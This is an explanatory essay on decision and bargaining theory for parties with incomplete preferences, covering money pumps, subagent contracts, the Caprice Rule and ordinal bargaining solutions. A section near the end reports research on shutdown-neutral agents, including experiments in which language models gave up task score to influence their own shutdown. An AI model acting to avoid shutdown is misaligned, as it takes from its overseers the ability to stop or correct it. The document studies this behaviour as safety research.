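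Suppose the group in the data sale gives A and B equal weight. The price cancels out because A receives whatever B pays, so the group's gain from trading is 20 − c. This runs from −10 to 10 over A's range, so the group can't rank trading against not trading. But the theorem also allows a group ranking to be complete when the individuals' rankings are not. The group could use 15 for A's loss and conclude that trading adds 5. That wouldn't contradict any of A's preferences, but it would settle a question A has left open, and the theorem gives no reason to choose 15 over 25. A group can also lack a complete ranking even though every individual has one, because it hasn't settled the weights.

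### A gamble that is better than its outcomes

Nash's bargainers can always toss a coin between two deals. Whether this helps a party with incomplete preferences is more controversial than it sounds.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. Write (4, −2) for gaining four apples and losing two oranges. The consumer doesn't prefer (4, −2) to the status quo, (0, 0), and doesn't prefer (−2, 4) to it either. But an even gamble between them gives one apple and one orange on average, and the consumer does prefer (1, 1) to the status quo. A multi-utility representation makes the gamble look good:

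| | (4, −2) | (−2, 4) | Even gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only apples count | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Both count equally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only oranges count | −2 | 4 | 1 |

The gamble is worth 1 on every weighing, so the consumer prefers it to the status quo. But it ends in (4, −2) or (−2, 4), never (1, 1), and the consumer prefers neither outcome to the status quo. Lederman's principle of negative dominance rules out the consumer's preference for the gamble, because it allows a preference for one lottery over another only if some possible outcome of the first is preferred to some possible outcome of the second. Every reasonable theory satisfies this principle when preferences are complete.

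One could blame the conflict on the assumption that the consumer values gambles at their average. But Lederman derives it from the independence axiom and a much weaker assumption, which is that the consumer values gambles at their average when only one fruit varies:

1. An even gamble between gaining and losing four apples is as good as nothing, and so is the same gamble with oranges.
2. By independence, a lottery with four equally likely tickets, (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4), is also as good as nothing.
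3. Improve two of the tickets by changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). By independence, the lottery is now better than nothing.
4. Two tickets, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in oranges, so an even gamble between them is as good as (4, −2). In the same way, (0, 4) and (−4, 4) together are as good as (−2, 4).
5. By independence again, the four-ticket lottery is as good as an even gamble between (4, −2) and (−2, 4). That gamble is therefore better than nothing, which violates negative dominance.

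The conflict doesn't depend on the consumer being neutral about risk. Lederman proves a similar result for someone who is risk-averse about each fruit, and another for someone who accepts some trade-offs between the fruits but not others.

Lederman proposes keeping negative dominance and weakening independence, and shows that such a theory is consistent. This would be a large change for bargaining theory, since Nash's argument and the multi-utility theorem both rely on independence. Giving up negative dominance instead would preserve both results, but it means accepting that a gamble can be better than getting nothing even though none of its outcomes is.

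### Two sealed envelopes

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) raised an earlier puzzle about gambles of this kind. It involves four items, A, A+, B and B+. You prefer A+ to A and B+ to B, but you have no preference between A and B, between A and B+, or between A+ and B.

Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two contracts, A and B, goes into the left envelope and which into the right, and you don't know how the coin landed. Someone then adds a dollar to the left envelope. Which envelope should you take?

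The left envelope has better prospects, since it offers even chances of A+ and B+ instead of A and B. In technical terms, it stochastically dominates the right one. But if the coin put A on the left, you would be choosing between A+ and B, and if it put B on the left, you would be choosing between B+ and A. You would have no preference in either case, so you know before looking that you would have no preference if you saw inside.

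Hare calls the view that you should choose by prospects Prospectism, and the opposing view Deferentialism. Deferentialism allows you to defer to your better-informed self, who would have no preference, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Hare's later book, *The Limits of Kindness*. Hare cautiously favours Prospectism. Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* answers the complaint that Prospectism can require a choice that could not turn out better than the alternative, but argues that Prospectism faces worse problems.

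Bader argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) for using stochastic dominance even if some outcomes can't be compared. Francis and Gustafsson agree in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, and rebut two standard arguments for the opposing view. Using stochastic dominance seems better, because both envelopes offer the same chances of the same contracts, and taking the right-hand envelope means giving up a free dollar.

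Taking the dollar doesn't violate negative dominance, because that principle compares every outcome of one gamble with every outcome of the other, and A+ is better than A. Deferentialism compares only the outcomes for the same coin result, so it is stronger. Someone can therefore reject Deferentialism and still think that Lederman's consumer shouldn't prefer the gamble.

### Two people and one coin

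Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, extend the problem to more than one person. Suppose Cara and Dev will each become an artist or a banker, and that the two careers are incomparable for both of them. There are two ways to let a coin decide:

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different careers | Cara is an artist, Dev a banker | Cara is a banker, Dev an artist |
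| Same career | Both are artists, and Cara gets a small raise | Both are bankers |

Each person has an even chance of each career under either plan. The only difference in their prospects is that Cara might get a raise under the same-career plan. So that plan is better for Cara and equally good for Dev, which seems to make it better overall. Tarsney and colleagues call the principle behind this last step Personal Good.

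But no outcome of the same-career plan is better overall than any outcome of the other plan. An outcome with two artists differs from one with an artist and a banker only in one person's career, and the two careers are incomparable. A small enough raise doesn't make them comparable. By negative dominance, the same-career plan is therefore not better.

Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument that the careers must be comparable after all. Even if they are right, it may not help a negotiator much, because someone can fail to work out which of two lives is better even if there is an answer. They also mention that one might resist the argument because it seems backwards for principles about lotteries to determine whether an artist's life and a banker's life can be compared.

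Another option is to reject Personal Good. Some egalitarians already do, because it covers only each person's prospects and leaves out how equal the final outcome is. But Tarsney and colleagues point out that this objection has no obvious connection with incomparability. They think it is more natural for people who believe in incomparability to give up negative dominance, and they suggest a weaker principle to replace it. On that principle, one lottery can be better than another only if, on every acceptable completion, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. These outcomes can differ from one completion to another.

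The same-career plan passes this test. If a completion ranks being an artist at least as high as being a banker, two artists with one raise beat one of each. If it ranks being a banker higher, two bankers do. Lederman's gamble passes too, since every row of the apples and oranges table has a positive number under at least one of the two trades. Tarsney and colleagues conjecture that the weaker principle avoids the conflict whenever there are finitely many possible outcomes. Deferentialists can't avoid the conflict this way, because their view implies the original version of negative dominance.

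The weaker principle seems better for bargaining. If Cara wants the same-career plan and Dev finds it equally good, a mediator would need a strong reason to deny that it is an improvement. Nobody can rank the final outcomes overall, but that doesn't seem like a strong enough reason.

### Settling a negotiation by coin toss

If the parties already accept both deals, neither side of this debate objects to a toss, because it just breaks a deadlock. Delecroix's three parties, for example, drew lots between their last two options. The two sides disagree about cases where a party will accept neither deal by itself.

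Suppose the health ministry can sign either of two treaties with a neighbour that would gain from either. Under one, the ministry would gain 4 units of lives saved and lose 2 units of pain relief. Under the other, it would gain 4 units of pain relief and lose 2 units of lives saved. A cautious ministry rejects both, because neither is better than no treaty on every weighing of lives against pain relief. If it accepts independence and values each benefit at its average, it will agree to toss a coin between the treaties, because the toss yields an average of 1 unit of each benefit and so is worth 1 on every weighing. If it accepts negative dominance instead, it will also refuse the toss, and there will be no treaty.

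The toss also has to be binding. Once the coin has landed, the ministry faces a treaty that it doesn't prefer to having no treaty. If it can still withdraw, its cautious rule requires it to, and the neighbour, who can foresee this, has little reason to toss the coin.

A less controversial solution may be to scale down the treaties, if that's possible. Half of each gives the ministry 1 unit of lives saved and 1 unit of pain relief for certain, which both sides of the debate would accept. So the ministry needs to flip a coin only if the treaties are indivisible and it can't sign both.

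A toss can't make the data sale acceptable to a cautious A. A toss is better than no deal on every weighing only if each weighing favours at least one of the deals. B will never pay more than 20 on average, so if A's loss is 30, any sale B would accept leaves A at least 10 worse off. Selling at 20 gives A a gain of between −10 and 10, and an even chance of that sale only narrows the range to between −5 and 5.

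## Whether trade exploits incomplete preferences or completes them

In the data sale, a permissive A could sell the data for 19, buy it back for 21 and end up 2 poorer. If B can repeat the two offers and A keeps accepting them, A loses 2 every time.

The same thing can happen with any three outcomes if the second is a slightly worse version of the first, and the agent prefers the first to the second but can't compare the third with either. Decision theorists call this a single-souring money pump, because the agent ends up with a soured version of what it had.

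In a single-sweetening money pump, the agent could end up with an improved version of what it started with. Suppose B will pay 19 for the data and then sell them back for 17. After both trades, A would have its data and an extra 2. But a cautious A refuses to sell, because the loss could be as high as 30. The name "money pump" is a little misleading here, since A loses nothing it had and only misses a gain that all its weighings favour.

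A could avoid both problems by filling the gaps in its preferences. If it decided that its loss was 15, for example, it would sell for 19 and refuse to buy the data back for 17 or 21. The disagreement is about whether a party has to do something like this to trade well.

### A committee in which every member has a veto

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, originally argued that gaps in an agent's preferences needn't be a weakness. His essay *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that won't swap anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy. Suppose the agent won't swap anchovy and pepperoni in either direction either, but prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Equal utility can't explain these refusals, because all three toppings would then need the same utility, which contradicts its preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

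Wentworth suggested that such an agent behaves like a committee in which each member has a complete ranking and can veto any trade. This amounts to a multi-utility representation combined with Bewley's inertia, since the committee accepts a trade only if it raises every member's utility. The agent's behaviour is path-dependent, because what it ends up with depends on what it started with.

Wentworth's main example was a financial market. If someone offers a market $5,000 for five shares, those shares can come from many combinations of owners. Each combination leaves a different distribution of wealth, so the market may respond differently to the next offer even though its total holdings are the same.

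Some readers objected that the model's behavior comes mostly from the unanimity rule and little from the members. Wentworth largely agreed. This makes the model more useful for bargaining theory, because it can then describe one person's conflict of values as well as a firm whose partners disagree, without assuming, as shard theory does, that the person literally contains competing parts. But the model doesn't determine what the committee chooses when it has no pizza yet and must pick between anchovy and mushroom.

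### How the members can gain from a contract

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, reject the earlier conclusion. They imagine two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and have these utilities:

| | John | David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The friends receive a few random offers to replace their current pizza, and accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, because John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second.

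Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. Together they would then have a complete ranking of the toppings, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. But this could be a bad deal for David if chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni are much more common than chances to swap mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let chance decide whether each friend gives up the veto, and set the probabilities so that the friends are exactly as likely to end up with anchovy as before.

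To see this with numbers, suppose that the friends start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. John gives up the veto for certain, and David gives it up with probability 7/9:

| Final pizza | No contract | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 28.0% |
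| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The contract shifts 4.8 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else, so both friends gain.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is available whenever a party prefers one outcome to another and can't compare some third outcome with either. The third outcome becomes steadily more likely as one member concedes more, and steadily less likely as the other does, so some pair of probabilities leaves its probability unchanged. If no such trio exists, any outcomes the party still can't compare can be treated as ties, and a utility function can describe its preferences. They conclude that only preferences a utility function can describe are stable, because a party with any others has a reason to change them.

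The data sale has the same structure. Suppose A is a firm with two partners, one of whom puts the loss from selling the data at 10 and the other at 30. The second partner vetoes selling for 19, and the first would veto buying the data back for 17. If each gives up that veto, the firm ends up with its data and a gain of 2.

The argument makes some strong assumptions. The members accept only immediate improvements when they trade, but they plan ahead when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this inconsistency but think it makes sense when a designer, evolution or a training process shapes the preferences in advance. They also suggest that far-sighted members could contract over what each pizza is worth for later trades. The members must also agree on how likely the offers are. If they don't, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although they might use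 bets or insurance instead.

Another difficulty is that many different contracts could complete the same preferences. Wentworth and Lorell describe the choice among them as a bargaining problem and accept that the members may fail to solve it. A firm whose partners can't agree on a price for the data may not find it any easier to agree on a contract about vetoes.

### Remembering what one has turned down

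The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that the contract improves on only one way of trading with incomplete preferences, the short-sighted veto. Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, applies to whole sequences of trades. The agent rules out a sequence if another available sequence is at least as good on every utility function in its set and better on at least one, then chooses freely among the rest.

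In the data sale, the rule has two effects:

- If A has sold the data for 19, it won't buy them back for 21, because it could have kept them for nothing.
- If A knows that it can sell for 19 and buy back for 17, it won't simply keep the data. It will sell, and then either keep the cash or buy the data back.

A can follow this rule without ever deciding whether 19 is better than the data. Following it protects A from both money pumps and leaves nothing for a contract to improve.

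Wentworth objects that planning ahead isn't enough, because the agent also needs to know which offers are coming. When someone offers the friends an anchovy pizza, they don't know whether they will later get a chance to swap it for pepperoni. Thornley answers by treating an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose A thinks B might later sell the data back for 17, and plans to accept if so. If A's loss is 30, selling gains 2 when B makes the second offer and loses 11 when B doesn't, so A breaks even at about an 85 percent chance of the second offer. If the chance is higher, A should sell, because selling is then better on every weighing, and if it is lower, A may do either.

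One critic argued that refusing is a mistake even at 50 percent. If B makes the second offer, selling turns out better than refusing, and if B doesn't, the two results are incomparable. But a general rule of preferring such gambles leads in a circle. Take someone who can't compare a career in law with one in music, even if the salary in either changes slightly. The rule implies all of the following:

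- Music is better than a coin toss that gives a slightly worse music career on heads and a slightly better legal career on tails.
- That toss is better than law.
- Law is better than a toss between a slightly worse legal career and a slightly better music career.
- That toss is better than music.

Thornley seems right to reject the rule, because it treats an incomparable result as at least as good. The same mistake made selling the data and buying them back look like two Pareto improvements.

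Thornley also doubts that bad trades would push an agent to complete its preferences. If the agent can see the later offers, it can plan for them. If it can't, missing a gain is like not buying a lottery ticket that turns out to win, which gives it no reason to change its preferences. A better-informed designer might still want to complete the agent's preferences, but this doesn't always help. Suppose a short-sighted agent must choose between two incomparable goods, and each is equally likely to be the one that can later be swapped for a better version of the other. Whichever good the designer makes the agent favour, the agent misses the improvement half the time.

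The Caprice Rule may also complete preferences gradually, as each choice restricts later ones. Thornley accepts that this could eventually happen if the agent faces a wide enough range of choices. But it needn't happen quickly. An agent following the rule can swap one good for another, swap back, and then refuse an improved version of the second good. An agent with complete preferences that made the first two swaps would be indifferent between the goods, so it would accept the improvement.

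Thornley concedes a more serious limitation, that the agent may have no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences, because turning a gap into a preference doesn't make the agent choose anything it currently disprefers. So even if trade doesn't force a party to complete its preferences, the party may not mind doing so.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley's reply is part of a broader criticism of a common argument in AI safety. Proponents of the argument claim that theorems show an agent will pursue dominated strategies (those worse than some available alternative) unless it acts as an expected utility maximizer. They conclude that advanced AI systems will be expected utility maximizers, because such systems will avoid dominated strategies.

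Thornley argues that there are no such theorems. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't concern losses from trade. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how the agent trades. Thornley adds that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

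One critic responded with a theorem. If an agent has a price for every switch between two outcomes, and can't lose money through a series of switches that ends where it began, then its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that it rules out only circular preferences, and an agent with a price for every switch can already compare every pair of outcomes.

The same critic said that any plain-English summary of a theorem leaves out conditions, and that other people had already questioned completeness. Both points are reasonable, but they mostly concern whether Thornley has found a widespread error. They don't show that agents with gaps in their preferences lose out by trading. Wentworth and Lorell's contract is a better challenge, because it gives such agents a reason to fill the gaps.

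### What planning and memory can guarantee

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that a rule similar to Thornley's works in general. Under this rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent discards any open plan that is worse than another open plan or was worse than an alternative at an earlier point, then picks freely from the rest. The agent's preferences don't have to be complete or even transitive, but they can't contain a cycle that includes a strict preference.

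What the agent needs depends on how much protection it wants:

- To avoid being forced into a sure loss, it needs neither planning nor memory, as long as it faces no uncertainty. But it can still drift into a loss through choices that its preferences merely permit, as A does when it buys the data back for 21.
- To avoid drifting into a loss as well, it can make a new plan at every step using the rule. This also works under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
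- If the probabilities do depend on its later plans, it can still use the rule while working backwards from the last choice to the first.
- It can also choose a good plan at the start and stick to it.

So A needs some idea of what its choices lead to, and either a memory of what it has passed up or the ability to stick to a plan. Most people can easily meet this requirement, but institutions can fail to. A firm whose negotiators change every year and leave no records could sell the data for 19 and buy them back for 21.

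Entirely unforeseen offers can still leave A with regrets, but Petersen notes that this is also true of agents with complete preferences.

Petersen then asks whether the rule completes the agent's preferences in practice. It doesn't if no new outcomes become available. If unforeseen outcomes do appear, the agent may lose some options but always keeps others. One result covers outcomes that fall into separate classes, where each outcome is comparable to every other outcome in its class and to none outside it. The agent can then still choose among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

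The data sale doesn't fit this result because its outcomes don't form separate classes. A prefers 31 in cash both to keeping the data and to 19 in cash, but it can't compare keeping the data with 19 in cash.

Wentworth objects that once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, since it could just as well have gone to the water. This seems right about what the mule wants, but someone who starts bargaining with it halfway to the hay may care more about where it is going.

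### When the counterparty controls the order of offers

Suppose B decides which offers A sees and when. The two money pumps give different results depending on how A trades:

| How A trades | Sell for 19, buy back for 21 | Sell for 19, buy back for 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissive, with no memory | May end with the data and 2 less | May end with the data and 2 more |
| Cautious veto | Keeps the data | Keeps the data and misses the gain |
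| Gaps filled, with a loss of 15 | Sells and keeps the cash | Sells and keeps the cash |
| Planning and memory | Keeps the data, or sells and keeps the cash | Sells, then keeps the cash or buys the data back |

B can drain A by repeating the offers only if A is permissive and has no memory. If A uses the cautious veto, B can't exploit it, but they may both miss out on good deals. An outsider could then earn a fee by arranging a contract between A's partners. Wentworth and Lorell see the same opportunity in financial markets.

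If A is going to complete its preferences, B has less to gain from arranging the offers and more to gain from influencing how A fills the gaps. B can buy the data for just over 12 if A settles on a loss of 12, but can't buy them profitably if A settles on 25.

Planning and memory stop B from profiting from the round trip, but the order of B's offers can still matter when A doesn't know what B will offer next. If B opens at 19 and A refuses, A can't later accept anything lower, because it would be worse than an offer it turned down. B should therefore open at 11, which A might accept because no earlier refusal rules it out, and raise the price only if A refuses. The rule prevents A from ending up with something it ranks below an alternative it knew about, but A can still sell for 11 when its loss may be as high as 30.

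### Incomplete preferences by design

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from the problem of making AI agents that don't resist shutdown. An agent that could achieve more by running longer may have a reason to prevent people from turning it off. If the agent were indifferent about when it shuts down, a slightly better result from a longer run would make it prefer the longer run, but a gap can survive such improvements.

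Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. Here, lacking a preference between options means choosing between them at random. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) train for this by reducing an agent's reward when it keeps choosing the same running time. In one of their tests, a language model has to summarize a legal case and has a 65 percent chance of being shut down early. It can reduce that chance to 25 percent, but the extra work lowers its score from 3 to 1 if it shuts down early and from 9 to 7 if it shuts down late. Its average score would still rise from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximized its expected score would do the extra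 work. A neutral model would refuse, because its score would be lower at either shutdown time.

Across four language models, this training reduced the share of answers in which the model gave something up to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. When the benefit of influencing shutdown was small, the reduction was 17 to 27 points. Cullen and colleagues reran their experiments after finding that the order of the options had partly caused some earlier results. The new results are encouraging, but the training did not eliminate the behaviour.

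In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality can make an agent forgo large gains. Suppose an agent collecting coins can run for two steps, or for five if it presses a button. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many extra coins the longer run offers. Cullen and colleagues report nearly perfect task performance for their language models, but they measure performance relative to the running time the model chose. They acknowledge that the expected total score would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. But an agent that maximized that score would prefer longer runs whenever they offered more, and Cullen and colleagues are trying to prevent that preference.

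The contract argument also challenges this proposal. If an agent can gain by trading off its results in short runs against those in long ones, it may again have a reason to influence its shutdown. Petersen's result about separate classes helps more here than in the data sale, because the agent isn't supposed to compare runs of different lengths, however good one of them is. Each length forms its own class, so the agent never has to favour one length over another. But an agent that picked a long run at random might still protect that plan against shutdown, so Petersen agrees that the proposal also needs Thornley's further conditions.

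## Bargaining from rankings alone

A party can rank every outcome and still lack the attitudes to gambles that the Nash solution needs. Suppose Ann and Ben each prefer more of the 100 units to less and prefer any share to nothing, but have no settled attitude to gambles. Any numbers that rise with their shares then describe their preferences equally well, so a bargaining rule should choose the same division whichever of these numbers a mediator uses. Bargaining theorists call this condition ordinal invariance. It is much stronger than Nash's scale invariance, which covers only changes to the zero and unit of each party's utility.

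### Why rankings are not enough for two parties

Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, argued that a mere ranking is not adequate for bargaining. The proof changes both parties' numbers in a way that leaves the graph of possible deals exactly as it was. Kıbrıs gives an example that also works for Ann and Ben. Let Ann's utility be a, her fraction of the units, and let Ben's be b, his fraction. The efficient deals are those where a + b = 1. Now renumber both utilities:

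- Ann's new utility is √a.
- Ben's new utility is 1 − √(1 − b).

Each formula rises with its party's share, so neither ranking changes. In an efficient deal, 1 − b equals a, so the new utilities also add up to 1 and the new graph is identical to the old one.

Suppose a rule gives Ann 25 units under the old numbers, which corresponds to the point (0.25, 0.75). The graph hasn't changed, so the rule must choose the same point under the new numbers. But Ann's new utility is 0.25 when she has only 6.25 units, so the rule has given her two different shares although neither person's preferences have changed.

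The only points that stay in place are the ones where Ann gets everything, Ben gets everything, or there is no deal. An ordinally invariant rule therefore has to select one of these three, and none is much of a compromise.

According to the summary of the reprinted paper, *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988), the argument does not use probabilities. Measuring strength of preference by gambles is one way around its conclusion, but any other cardinal measure would also work. Shapley thought using such a measure was realistic, because bargainers have to decide how badly they want something as well as what they want.

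The result assumes that the rule depends only on the graph. If the mediator knows that the good consists of 100 identical units, she can propose 50 each without measuring anyone's utility. So Ann and Ben can still reach a reasonable compromise, but only by using some fact besides their two rankings.

The argument also fails if the list of deals is finite. Suppose Ann and Ben can only divide the good in steps of 25 units, which gives each of them five utility levels. An increasing renumbering that maps these five levels onto themselves must leave each one unchanged. Kıbrıs notes that many ordinally invariant rules exist in this case. They include fallback bargaining, in which the parties move down their rankings together until they reach a deal they have all named. The drawback is that adding an option to the list can change the result, as it could with prices in Delecroix's protocol.

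### Why a third party makes a difference

*An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014) reports that Shapley's result discouraged work on ordinal bargaining, even though Shapley later found that the result doesn't extend to three parties.

If Eli joins Ann and Ben in dividing the 100 units, a renumbering that preserves the graph must preserve it for each pair when the third person gets nothing. Ann's renumbering still fixes Ben's, but it also fixes Eli's, and so does Ben's. These requirements can all hold only if the three people have the same renumbering and it leaves 50 at 50. Deals in which all three get something then fix the other levels in the same way, so Shapley's trick doesn't work here.

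The Shapley–Shubik rule, named after Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, uses these fixed levels to find a deal:

1. Find a level for each person such that any two of them can have theirs if the third gets only what disagreement would give. Here the level is 50 units each.
2. Find new levels such that any two people can have theirs if the third gets the level from step 1. With 50 units gone, the other two get 25 each.
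3. Repeat, always giving the third person the latest level. The levels are then 37.5, 31.25 and so on, and they approach 33.3.

Each step requires knowing only which deals are efficient and which deals each person finds equally good, and people's rankings are enough to determine both. With only Ann and Ben, the same procedure never converges. Each can have 100 if the other gets nothing, but at the next step each can have only 0 if the other gets 100, so the levels alternate between 100 and 0 forever.

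Three people dividing a single good get a third each under this rule, however cautious any of them is about gambles. But the rule doesn't always equalize physical amounts. If every unit delivered to Eli used up two units from the pool, Ann and Ben would still get 33.3 each but Eli would get 16.7. An ordinal rule must treat this case the same as one where Eli's units are only numbered differently.

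*Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments* (Kıbrıs, 2004) proves that no ordinally invariant rule satisfies Nash's other three axioms. It also proves that the Shapley–Shubik rule is the only ordinally invariant rule that is Pareto optimal and symmetric and satisfies a weaker form of contraction independence. Under this weaker form, removing deals must leave the result unchanged only if the efficient deals found along the way, such as 50–50–0, remain available. Kıbrıs suggests that the rule might help explain why equal division is so common in bargaining experiments, but this is fairly speculative, since most such experiments have two people and Kıbrıs knew of none with three.

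People can also approach the rule's outcome by negotiating, without an arbitrator. *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule* (Vidal-Puga, 2015) describes a negotiation in which two people make a provisional agreement and the third tries to win one of them over with a counter-offer. Anyone left out can usually reopen the talks, until the rounds run out. When there are 100 units to share, the person who responds to the opening offer gets nothing with one round, 50 with two, 25 with three and 37.5 with four. The other two split the rest equally. As the number of rounds grows, everyone's share approaches a third, given some assumptions about how people break ties.

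*An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players* (Safra and Samet, 2004) extended the Shapley–Shubik rule to larger groups, and Safra and Samet published a second family of ordinal solutions a year later. Kıbrıs calls the formulas quite complicated and so restricts the analysis to three parties. These rules don't help Ann and Ben, who can't recruit Eli without giving him a share.

### The Nash solution as a contest of threats

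Two parties can do better if their rankings also cover some gambles. Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, define an ordinal Nash solution that mentions preferences but no utilities. Write p·x for a gamble that gives deal x with probability p and disagreement otherwise. A deal y is a solution if it passes this test for every other deal x and every probability p:

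- If Ann prefers p·x to y, then Ben finds p·y at least as good as x.
- If Ben prefers p·x to y, then Ann finds p·y at least as good as x.

*The Nash Solution*, a chapter of the textbook *A Course in Game Theory* by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, presents the test as an argument between the two. Ann objects to y by demanding x and threatening a step that would make the talks fail with probability 1 − p. Her threat is credible because she would rather take that risk for x than settle for y. Ben has a counterobjection if, facing the same risk, he would rather hold out for y than accept x. A deal is stable if every objection has a counterobjection.

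Ann's utility is still her number of units. The table shows how much risk of breakdown each person would accept in a dispute over one of her demands:

| Ben's utility | Ann has | Ann demands | Most risk Ann accepts | Most risk Ben accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square root of his share | 50 | 60 | 16.7% | 10.6% |
| Square root of his share | 66.7 | 80 | 16.7% | 22.5% |
| His share | 50 | 60 | 16.7% | 20% |

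In the top row, Ann can threaten a 13 percent risk, which she would accept and Ben wouldn't, so the even split isn't stable. In the other two rows, Ben can answer any threat that Ann is willing to make. The splits in those two rows are the Nash solutions from the original 100-unit example. Ben gets so much less when he is cautious because he gives in to threats he would otherwise resist.

The equivalence holds for any two expected utility maximizers. If we set each party's utility at disagreement to zero, then p·x has expected utility p × u(x).

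1. Ann has an objection when p × u₁(x) > u₁(y), which means that p is above u₁(y)/u₁(x).
2. Ben can answer it when p × u₂(y) ≥ u₂(x), which means that p is at least u₂(x)/u₂(y).
3. So Ben can answer every objection in favour of x exactly when u₂(x)/u₂(y) ≤ u₁(y)/u₁(x).
4. Multiplying out gives u₁(x) × u₂(x) ≤ u₁(y) × u₂(y).

Ben's objections lead to the same inequality, so a deal is stable exactly when no other deal has a higher product of gains, which is Nash's formula. Osborne and Rubinstein find the product hard to interpret by itself and treat it as a technical device, so they prefer to use the version with threats as the definition.

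The word "ordinal" can mislead here, because the test doesn't satisfy ordinal invariance in Shapley's sense. It depends on how the parties rank gambles, but only gambles between a deal and disagreement, so checking whether a deal is stable never requires Ben to consider a coin toss between 40 units and 70.

The test is also closely linked to haggling. Suppose Ann and Ben take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a risk of ending the talks. If that risk is 10 percent and Ben has the square-root utility, Ann asks for 70.1 units on her turn, and Ben offers her 63.1 on his. If the risk is 1 percent, these become 67.0 and 66.3. *The Nash Solution* proves that both offers converge to the Nash solution as the risk approaches zero.

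The same chapter describes a shorter game, due to Howard, that reaches the Nash solution exactly:

1. Ann names a deal y.
2. Ben names a deal x and a probability p.
3. With probability 1 − p, the talks end in disagreement.
4. Otherwise, Ann chooses between x and p·y.

An arbitrator could run this game without knowing either person's utility function. Nobody declares utilities, so false declarations aren't a problem. But Ann and Ben must know each other's preferences well enough to predict each other's choices.

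### Parties who don't maximize expected utility

Because the definition uses only preferences, it can also apply to people who violate the independence axiom. Suppose Ben values every unit equally but is pessimistic about chances, so he treats a probability of p as if it were p², and a 90 percent chance as 81 percent. If p is his chance of getting 50 units by holding out, he will hold out instead of accepting 40 when p² × 50 is at least 40, so he accepts a risk of up to 10.6 percent of getting nothing. The Ben with the square-root utility accepts the same risk. The two Bens agree about every gamble that the test uses, so the pessimistic one also ends up with 33.3 units, even though he doesn't maximize expected utility.

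Rubinstein and colleagues extended the solution to a family of such preferences. Grant and Kajii (1995), in *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory*, object that the family is too narrow because it excludes two of the best-known alternatives to expected utility. One of these is rank-dependent utility, which adjusts probabilities much as the pessimistic Ben does. Omitting these alternatives is a serious limitation because economists developed them to explain choices like those in Allais's example.

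Grant and Kajii show that the analysis can be extended to a wider class of preferences, those with what they call a disagreement linear representation. Roughly, the party must rank gambles between a deal and disagreement by multiplying the deal's probability by some number assigned to the deal. The pessimistic Ben meets this condition, and his number is the square root of his share. The class includes some rank-dependent preferences, but requiring such a number reintroduces much of the cardinal information.

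### When a party can't rank the gambles

Both versions of the theory assume that Ben can always decide whether a risk is worth taking. The following extension drops that assumption by allowing incomplete preferences. It is an original derivation, not a published result.

Suppose Ben can rank all the shares but cannot choose between the straight-line and square-root utilities when he considers gambles. He prefers one gamble to another only if its expected utility is higher under both functions. Ann's preferences are complete.

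The test then becomes ambiguous in two places. Ben's objection could require both functions to favour his gamble, or only one. The same is true of his counterobjection. Repeating the calculation for each combination gives four different answers:

| Ben can object if | Ben can answer an objection if | Ann's share in a stable deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| either function favours it | both functions favour it | no stable deal |
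| both functions favour it | both functions favour it | 66.7 |
| either function favours it | either function favours it | 50 |
| both functions favour it | either function favours it | anything from 50 to 66.7 |

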